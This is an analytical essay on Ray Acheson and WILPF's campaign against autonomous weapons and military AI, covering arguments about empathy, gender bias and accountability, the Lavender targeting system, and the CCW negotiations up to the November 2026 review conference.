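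Some target profiles, however, describe objects rather than people. Israel's Iron Dome shoots down short-range rockets, so questions about the target's sex or civilian status don't arise. *Sex and Drone Strikes* therefore offers a much stronger argument for banning weapons that target people than for banning autonomous weapons in general. Article 36 argued for the narrower ban in 2019, but added that it would not deal with all the dangers.

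### WILPF in Stop Killer Robots

WILPF was a founding member of Stop Killer Robots and sat on its steering committee, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Preventing the development of autonomous weapon systems*. WILPF does not give a joining date, but it probably joined in 2013. The coalition demonstrated outside the British Parliament that April, and Reaching Critical Will's reports on UN discussions of autonomous weapons begin the same year. The biography published with Acheson's essay lists Acheson personally as a member of the steering group.

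Reaching Critical Will did much the same work for this campaign as for others, including producing a daily report at each UN meeting on autonomous weapons. The coalition gave small grants to WILPF groups in Africa for work with their own governments, and supported two papers that Acheson wrote in 2020.

The talks had moved to the CCW in Geneva in 2014. Acheson (2018) described them in *To Preserve Our Humanity, We Must Ban Killer Robots*, an October 2018 article in the American magazine The Nation. By then, about 26 countries supported a ban. At the latest meeting, the United States, Russia, Israel, South Korea and Australia had called any concrete action premature, which was enough to stop it under the consensus rule. Acheson asked whether the majority would write new law without the objectors, as other governments had done with the nuclear ban treaty a year earlier. Acheson also saw allies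 outside diplomacy. About 4,000 Google employees had signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to apply artificial intelligence to drone strikes, and Google's executives said they would not renew the contract.

### The case against killer robots

*A WILPF Guide to Killer Robots* (Acheson, 2020), the third edition of WILPF's handbook for activists, repeats much of the *Nation* article word for word and adds a chapter on gender. In the guide, Acheson defines killer robots as weapons that operate without "meaningful human control" over when, where and against whom they use force.

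Acheson first argues that soldiers can feel empathy and machines cannot. A soldier ordered to massacre a village may hesitate, feel pity or refuse, while a machine would carry out its program. In the chapter on gender, Acheson connects this with military training, which they say has tended to break down recruits' moral sense and replace it with a masculinity that equates strength with violence. An autonomous weapon would complete the process because it would have no conscience. This makes the contrast between soldier and machine less sharp, since by Acheson's own account armies already suppress much of the empathy on which the argument relies. But they do not suppress all of it, and a commander planning an atrocity still has to worry about who will take part.

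Acheson's second argument is that autonomous weapons would make governments more willing to use force. A government that risks no soldiers faces less political opposition to going to war, and voters may stop following a war if no bodies come home. Acheson expects rich countries to use the weapons on people who cannot detect an attack or respond with similar weapons, which would shift the danger from the attacker's troops to everyone else. Acheson supports this argument with a plausible analogy to armed drones, but does not estimate how many strikes happened only because drones were available. The same reasoning also counts against long-range missiles and good body armour, which is a problem for someone who wants to ban only autonomous weapons, but an antimilitarist can accept it.

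Acheson also doubts that software can tell a civilian from a fighter. They quote Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who says this depends on judging human intentions from things like tone of voice and body language. Better technology could weaken this argument more than any of Acheson's others. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) answers that critics misunderstand the legal rule, which forbids combatants to make civilians the object of attack or to attack indiscriminately. It also argues that critics define autonomous weapons too broadly. If the duty belongs to the combatant, a commander might lawfully use a weapon that cannot recognise civilians, provided there are none where it operates, which is more likely at sea than in a city. The complaint about definitions has some merit here, since the guide opens its survey with "more than 380 partly autonomous weapon systems",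 a category wide enough to include missile defences.

Autonomous weapons would also make it harder to hold anyone responsible for killing civilians. If a robot did so, a court might look to the commander who sent it, the programmer or the manufacturer, and each could blame the others. "We can't lock up a machine for committing war crimes", Acheson wrote in The Nation. Lawmakers could solve part of this problem by deciding in advance who is responsible for what. Helene Kazan, another contributor to the collection that Jones and colleagues introduced, suggests creating "war torts", which would provide some accountability for harm from autonomous weapons. Compensation would not replace punishment, though, and *Sex and Drone Strikes* had already shown how hard it is to hold anyone responsible when human beings fire the missiles and the government keeps its reasons secret.

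Acheson developed the gender argument in two papers published in October 2020. Acheson (2020) summarises both in *New publications provide feminist perspectives on autonomous weapon systems*. *Autonomous Weapons and Patriarchy* presents the weapons as products of wider structures of violence, which a ban on the technology alone would leave in place. *Autonomous Weapons and Gender-Based Violence* discusses sexual violence and connects how hard it is to assign responsibility for a machine's acts with the impunity people who commit gendered violence already enjoy.

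### Would machines behave better than soldiers?

Some roboticists and lawyers reply to the argument from empathy that soldiers commit many crimes because they are frightened, exhausted or want revenge. A machine feels none of this, they say, so it could wait longer before firing and would not go on a rampage or commit rape.

Acheson calls the claim about rape a myth. States and armed groups order sexual violence to terrorise a population, and a government that orders soldiers to do this could program a machine to do it. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) has published a similar reply. The reply says that people wrongly see wartime rape as a breakdown of discipline, when in fact armed forces use it strategically, and that a human soldier at least has the free will to refuse.

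This defeats the claim that robots could never commit sexual violence, but it does not show that they would commit as much of it as soldiers do, because some soldiers rape without orders and a machine would not. The guide gives no example of anyone designing a machine to commit sexual violence. Acheson gives a better answer in the same passage by pointing out that war itself makes sexual violence more common, during the fighting and afterwards, by breaking up communities and deepening inequality between men and women. An army of robots would not change that, and it could lead to more sexual violence if Acheson is right that such an army makes war more likely.

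The wider dispute about emotion is harder to settle. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, challenges objections that rest on human qualities, including the claim that machines cannot obey the laws of war because they lack understanding and compassion. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues, by contrast, that defenders of autonomous weapons idealise how these weapons would work in a real war and neglect the history of systematic killing.

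Whether a perfectly obedient weapon would be better than human soldiers depends largely on who commands it. It would be an improvement on a vengeful platoon if the commander means to follow the law. But if the commander means to empty a village, it would remove one of the few remaining obstacles, which is that soldiers might refuse. Defenders of the weapons tend to have the lawful commander in mind, while Acheson is thinking of the other. Both kinds exist and either could buy the weapon, so Acheson's worry is reasonable even if the average machine would behave better than the average soldier.

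### Whether correcting bias is enough

Acheson describes two ways prejudice could enter an autonomous weapon. It could enter by accident, through the kinds of errors found in other software. Facial recognition software has trouble with people of colour, voice recognition has trouble with women's voices, and in one case image software labelled anyone standing in a kitchen as a woman. The same kind of error in a weapon could kill someone. A government could also deliberately set the weapon to attack people of a particular ethnicity, religion or sex.

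Shimona Mohan and Dongyoun Cho, researchers at the UN's disarmament institute (UNIDIR), share much of the first concern. In a 2024 factsheet, they warn that a weapon might misidentify women as non-human objects or civilian men as combatants. They trace bias to poor data, to models that amplify it and to the people who build and operate the systems. They recommend more representative data, audits, staff training, and considering each new weapon's effects on different genders during the legal reviews that governments already carry out. They concede that most of the evidence comes from civilian systems.

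Diplomats at the CCW have taken a similar approach. According to UNIDIR, they began discussing bias in data and algorithms in 2019, and from 2021 treated gender bias as one of the risks to reduce. Gender bias stayed on the agenda in 2022 and 2023 but did not appear in the final documents. In 2024 a group of governments submitted a working paper on how to address it.

Acheson thinks this kind of repair cannot solve the problem. In the essay for the Danish university, they argue that a weapon built in a patriarchal and racist society will carry that society's biases from the start, and that a system that keeps learning may strengthen those biases in ways its engineers do not foresee. This is a reason to think bias is likely, but not that nobody could reduce it. Soldiers can absorb the same biases from society, and engineers can at least run the same test on a machine ten thousand times. A 2021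 review that the UNIDIR researchers cite found gender bias in 44 per cent of 133 AI systems, which is a large share, but not evidence that bias is inevitable.

An audit would not catch deliberate discrimination, because it looks for departures from what the designers intended. If the army that orders the weapon also reviews it, the weapon will pass. A treaty would not bind a government that refused to join it, but it could make the weapon harder to buy and its use harder to defend.

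The reasoning in *Sex and Drone Strikes* gives Acheson their most convincing reply, which applies even when the software makes no recognition errors. If an army's rule is to treat unknown men in a certain area as militants, a system that perfectly identifies adult men, whatever their skin colour or clothing, will apply that rule to more of them. Better data will not fix this because the fault is in the rule.

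WILPF's *Submission to the UN Secretary-General's Report on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024) discusses a real case, Lavender, a system the Israeli military used to generate lists of people to kill. Acheson did not sign the submission, and WILPF UK's *Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024) credits a member, Taniel Yusef, as a contributor, but the submission closely follows the arguments of Acheson's guide. Reportedly, the only human check on Lavender's lists was to confirm that each target was a man, which could not catch any man listed by mistake. Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because it produced names and did not itself attack. If the report is accurate, a person was involved in the process but was there to apply the same proxy that Acheson had criticised ten years earlier.

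So correcting data and software is not enough. But a government could also correct the rule, for example by forbidding any profile that uses sex as a sign of militancy, and the reviews that Mohan and Cho propose could in principle check for such profiles. Designers might get around the prohibition with substitutes for sex, such as height or gait. That is a good reason to ban all target profiles of people, but not to ban a weapon that only attacks rockets. To justify banning that weapon, Acheson has to rely on the arguments about war becoming easier and about who profits from it, which do not depend on gender bias.

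Those arguments are also hard to confine to autonomous weapons. In an article that Jones and colleagues summarise, Emily Jones questions treating such weapons as exceptional, since people and machines already fight together in many ways and military technology depends on civilian technology. Lavender illustrates her point. By 2025, WILPF was calling for a ban on all military use of AI.

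## Opposition to state violence and to all military AI, 2021 to 2026

In *Abolishing State Violence* (2022), Acheson argues that police, prisons, surveillance, borders, war, nuclear weapons and capitalism support one another, and that the people trying to abolish any of them should see each other as allies. Three years later, WILPF called for a ban on all military AI.

### Seven institutions

Each of the book's seven chapters covers the origins and history of one institution, according to Swanson (2022), who reviewed it for the antiwar organisation World BEYOND War. Acheson traces these institutions to patriarchy, racism, militarism, settler colonialism and capitalism, which is itself one of the seven. Acheson uses "abolition" to mean both taking money, weapons and staff away from the institutions and building other ways for people to keep safe and look after each other.

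Acheson took up surveillance again in 2025. Some police forces use software that predicts crime from racial profiles, neighbourhoods and people's economic status. Acheson objects that this treats risk as something inside a person who has not yet done anything. Acheson sees the same reasoning when governments treat migrants as inherently criminal, or kill unidentified people because their behaviour resembles that of militants. Some companies also work in both border surveillance and warfare. The American firm Anduril started in 2017 with surveillance systems for the perimeters of military bases, then built towers on the Mexican border, and later won contracts for attack drones. In January 2025 it announced a billion-dollar factory that could eventually make tens of thousands of autonomous systems and weapons a year.

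This is good evidence that border control and war share suppliers and habits of thought, but it doesn't show that one cannot end without the other. South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons and kept its police, prisons and borders, and Acheson's own successes at the UN came from opposing one kind of weapon at a time. These examples don't contradict a more modest version of the thesis, that separate movements do better when they understand what they have in common.

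Brown (2023), reviewing the book for the journal International Affairs, called it a "convincing and optimistic account" of what community organising can change. Swanson, a fellow campaigner, raised the worry that criminals would take advantage, and recommended the book as a way to begin answering it. That worry is more serious for some of the seven institutions than for others. An abolitionist can point out that most countries have no nuclear weapons, but every modern country has police and prisons.

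### The submission of April 2025

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI, mainly on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons. Acheson wrote WILPF's reply, *WILPF Inputs to the UN Secretary-General's Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and submitted it on 7 April. Acheson repeated the arguments about empathy and gender bias that they had made against killer robots, but WILPF now asked governments to stop all military use of AI and to pursue a global prohibition. The ban would cover predicting an enemy's movements and managing supplies as well as choosing targets.

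Part of Acheson's newer case against military AI is that it is unreliable. A system that keeps learning may change its behaviour in ways that neither its designer nor its operator understands, which engineers call the black box problem. Language models also make things up. Acheson cites a 2024 Australian government trial in which AI summarised documents less well than people did. Acheson also cites alarm in the press over OpenAI's agreement in early 2025 to work with the US national laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons.

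Acheson also argues that military AI threatens the privacy of people far from any war. Companies train large commercial models on data that includes personal information. Acheson quotes the researchers Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, who say nobody has a reliable way to stop the models from exposing it. An army that adopts such a model may therefore gain access to information that people gave to a company for another purpose. The law professor Asaf Lubin argues that the duty to spare civilians in war covers this kind of intelligence work as well as attacks. If he is right, a breach of privacy could violate the laws of war even without an attack.

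The environmental argument is the weakest of the additions. Acheson cites forecasts that data centres' demand for power will grow by 160 per cent by 2030, and that their emissions will total 2.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent by then. Acheson also rejects nuclear power as a remedy, because companies often mine uranium and store waste on Indigenous peoples' land. But they acknowledge that all these harms come from commercial AI, and give no estimate of how much energy armed forces use for AI. A ban on military AI would leave most data centres running. Acheson accepts that the argument applies to commercial AI too and asks governments to reduce the use of AI overall, which is a separate campaign from banning military AI.

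Acheson rejects regulation because companies profit from military AI. Acheson makes much of this argument in "The Tech Broligarch Nightmare", a February 2025 column for the left-wing American magazine CounterPunch. According to the research group Tech Inquiry, Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company received about $28 billion from government military budgets between 2018 and 2022. Venture capital firms reportedly put nearly $100 billion more into military technology start-ups from 2021 to 2023. Google's executives backed away from Project Maven in 2018 after staff protested, but in February 2025 the company dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. Acheson concludes that companies with so much to gain will keep finding new uses for the technology, and that "governance is insufficient" to stop them.

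The figures show a profit motive, but arms makers also profited from landmines and cluster munitions, and many governments banned those anyway. Profit is also not the only motive. Acheson's own examples include a French government agency with an annual budget of €300 million, set up because France wants its own military algorithms. A government that fears depending on foreign software would have a reason to build military AI even if no company made money from it. Acheson has continued to write about militarism for CounterPunch, including a 2026 column titled "Boys With Toys Try to Blow Up Iran".

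### Lavender

Acheson's main example of military AI in use is Lavender, the Israeli system that generated lists of people to kill in Gaza. Yuval Abraham described the system in an investigation published in April 2024 by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that early in the war Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army relied on the system despite knowing that about one in ten of its identifications was wrong. One officer spent around 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was male. Another system, called "Where's Daddy?", tracked the people on the list so that the air force could bomb them at home, where their families and neighbours often died with them. Two of the officers said that the army allowed a strike on a junior militant to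 kill up to 15 or 20 civilians.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules require an analyst to examine each target independently. Acheson does not mention this reply. The officers were anonymous, and outsiders cannot check their figures. Still, the two accounts conflict more over how people used the software than over the software itself, since a database works as a kill list if the officer who is supposed to examine each name approves it in 20 seconds.

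If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 people on the list should not have been there. If engineers then cut the error rate to one in a hundred, and the army responded by listing ten times as many people, the number of mistakes would be the same. This is the most persuasive form of Acheson's claim that AI expands violence, because it allows for the technology to improve. However, it depends on commanders deciding to use the improvement to attack more people.

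### A perfect killing machine that makes mistakes

Acheson writes that algorithms would create "a perfect killing machine", and soon afterwards quotes the scholar Dan McQuillan, who thinks AI is dangerous in war because it is "a bit crap". The two claims are compatible, because Acheson means that a machine feels no pity and will not refuse an order, while McQuillan means that AI is incompetent. A system can be bad at telling a farmer from a fighter and still kill either one when ordered to. That combination would be worse than either fault alone, because a soldier who is reluctant to kill sometimes notices a mistake.

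Acheson says a machine would simply do what its programmers told it to, but also that a learning system may do things nobody programmed. These claims are in tension, because a machine can't be both perfectly obedient and unpredictable. Developers have also trained some commercial language models to refuse some requests. An army could buy or build a model without those limits, but the lack of restraint would then be the army's choice, not a fixed property of AI.

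Some of the evidence on reliability is already out of date. The Australian trial tested an older model, and the models available in December 2026 summarise documents far better. A campaigner who relies on that trial will lose the argument as soon as an officer tries a current model. The concern about opacity holds up better. Nobody can yet explain fully how a large model arrives at a particular answer, and good average performance is little assurance that a system will work when an enemy is trying to deceive it.

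Other arguments don't depend on AI being inaccurate, and better AI strengthens some of them. More capable software can find out more about people from the same data, which increases the threat to privacy. Acheson's earlier objections about easier wars, unclear responsibility and the treatment of unknown men as militants would still apply if AI became more accurate. Acheson's case for restricting military AI would be stronger if Acheson started from these points and wrote less about hallucinations.

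### What a total ban would give up

Defenders of military AI say it can make attacks more precise. Software that compares a target list with recent images might detect that a building has become a school, which a tired analyst might miss. AI can also help intercept missiles and drones that arrive faster than people can react. A country under attack has a particularly strong claim to such defences, and Acheson notes that AI-powered drones from the European company Helsing are already in use in Ukraine. Armies could also use AI to find landmines, translate for prisoners or get wounded people to hospital.

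Acheson replies that people promised precision from drones too, and that signature strikes then caused thousands of civilian casualties. This is a good reason to distrust the promise, but it doesn't show whether drones killed more civilians than artillery or piloted aircraft would have in the same places, and Acheson doesn't make that comparison. Their discussion of software that assesses the danger to victims of domestic violence has the same gap. Acheson points to women who suffered further abuse or died after the software failed to predict it, but doesn't compare its errors with the fatal misjudgements that police officers would also make without it.

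The submission has no exception for defence or for rescuing people. WILPF also asks each government to stop using military AI now, without waiting for a global ban. The governments most likely to listen would give up the technology first, while their rivals kept it. Antimilitarists such as WILPF can accept this because they don't think better air defence is the way to make people safe, but someone who believes a country may defend itself by force has little reason to agree.

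A total ban would also be very hard to verify. Inspectors can look for warheads and the factories that make them, but a general's staff can run a language model on the same computers they use for email.

Most governments that want new rules ask for much less than Acheson does. They would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others, and Stop Killer Robots seeks a treaty along these lines. In a working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and limiting others to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. Human Rights Watch (2026) also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Missile defences could remain legal under such rules.

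A treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover a system like Lavender, which only lists targets, however little attention the officers paid. SIPRI (2025) warned that states may be missing an opportunity to connect their talks on autonomous weapons with the wider discussion of military AI. Acheson is right that the wider problem needs attention, but governments could address it without banning all military AI. They could, for example, require a real investigation of each target before an attack and make commanders keep a record of it.

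In practice Acheson's programme pursued both aims. Reaching Critical Will's *December 2025 E-News* (2025) describes the programme's voice as "unique" in connecting autonomous weapons with other military uses of AI and with the use of AI in controlling nuclear weapons. Reaching Critical Will (2025) also urged governments to start negotiating the narrower treaty when it reported on the CCW's September 2025 session.

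### Reporting on the draft treaty

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts had until the end of 2026 to agree on elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. On 28 January its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, discussed a new draft online with observers (states outside the convention, international organisations and campaigners). Acheson (2026) reported on the meeting the same day in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*.

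The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (2025) describes a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The chair's team had restored "identify", and a few observers feared that this would narrow the definition, since a weapon would have to do three things instead of two to fall under the rules. A manufacturer might argue that a weapon that only matches a heat pattern does not identify anything. The chair had added a paragraph to prevent this reading, but these observers thought it inadequate.

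Acheson also described a loophole in the draft that would let a state develop or acquire prohibited weapons for training and for working out countermeasures. The chair said this came from the treaty banning cluster munitions. Other participants replied that the exception in that treaty comes with reporting requirements, which the draft had left out. Some also objected that the draft recommended rather than required legal reviews, testing and training, and some wanted an explicit ban on weapons that target people.

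The report is much drier than Acheson's editorials from the arms trade conference in 2015. Acheson goes through the draft section by section, attributes objections to "some" or "a few" participants without naming them, and never mentions a ban on all military AI. A diplomat who disagrees with everything in the 2025 submission could still use the report. Acheson writes that most observers thought the draft was a good basis for negotiations, but observers have no vote, and the states most likely to block a treaty are parties to the convention.

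That became clear at the group's last session, which ended in early September with a final report adopted by consensus. Human Rights Watch says Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on weakening it. The final text still describes autonomous weapons and affirms that complying with international law requires human judgement and control. But the group removed references to ethics and to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, issues Acheson had covered in arguing about black boxes. It also limited the text to the laws of war and left out human rights law, which matters most when police or border guards use the same machines.

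### The review conference of November 2026

By then 76 states supported moving to negotiations, up from 42 that had made a joint statement a year earlier. According to Human Rights Watch, 70 of the 76 were parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, formally proposed that the review conference in Geneva launch the negotiations. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

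The conference required consensus, so the majority could not decide the matter. It ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* that Russia had blocked formal negotiations. Activists also blamed the United States.

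The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement this year. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Beatrice Fihn, who led ICAN when it won the Nobel Peace Prize and now runs the advocacy group Lex International, said governments had put off the problem for another two years.

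Supporters could still negotiate without the objectors, as states did with the nuclear ban treaty. In den Bosch had said in March that a breakaway treaty was a risk if the Geneva talks failed, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters. Such a treaty might affect its members more than the nuclear ban affects its own, since many of the states that want rules on autonomous weapons could afford to build or buy them. Members might also leave if they felt threatened. Several European countries have recently withdrawn from the treaty banning landmines because they fear Russia.
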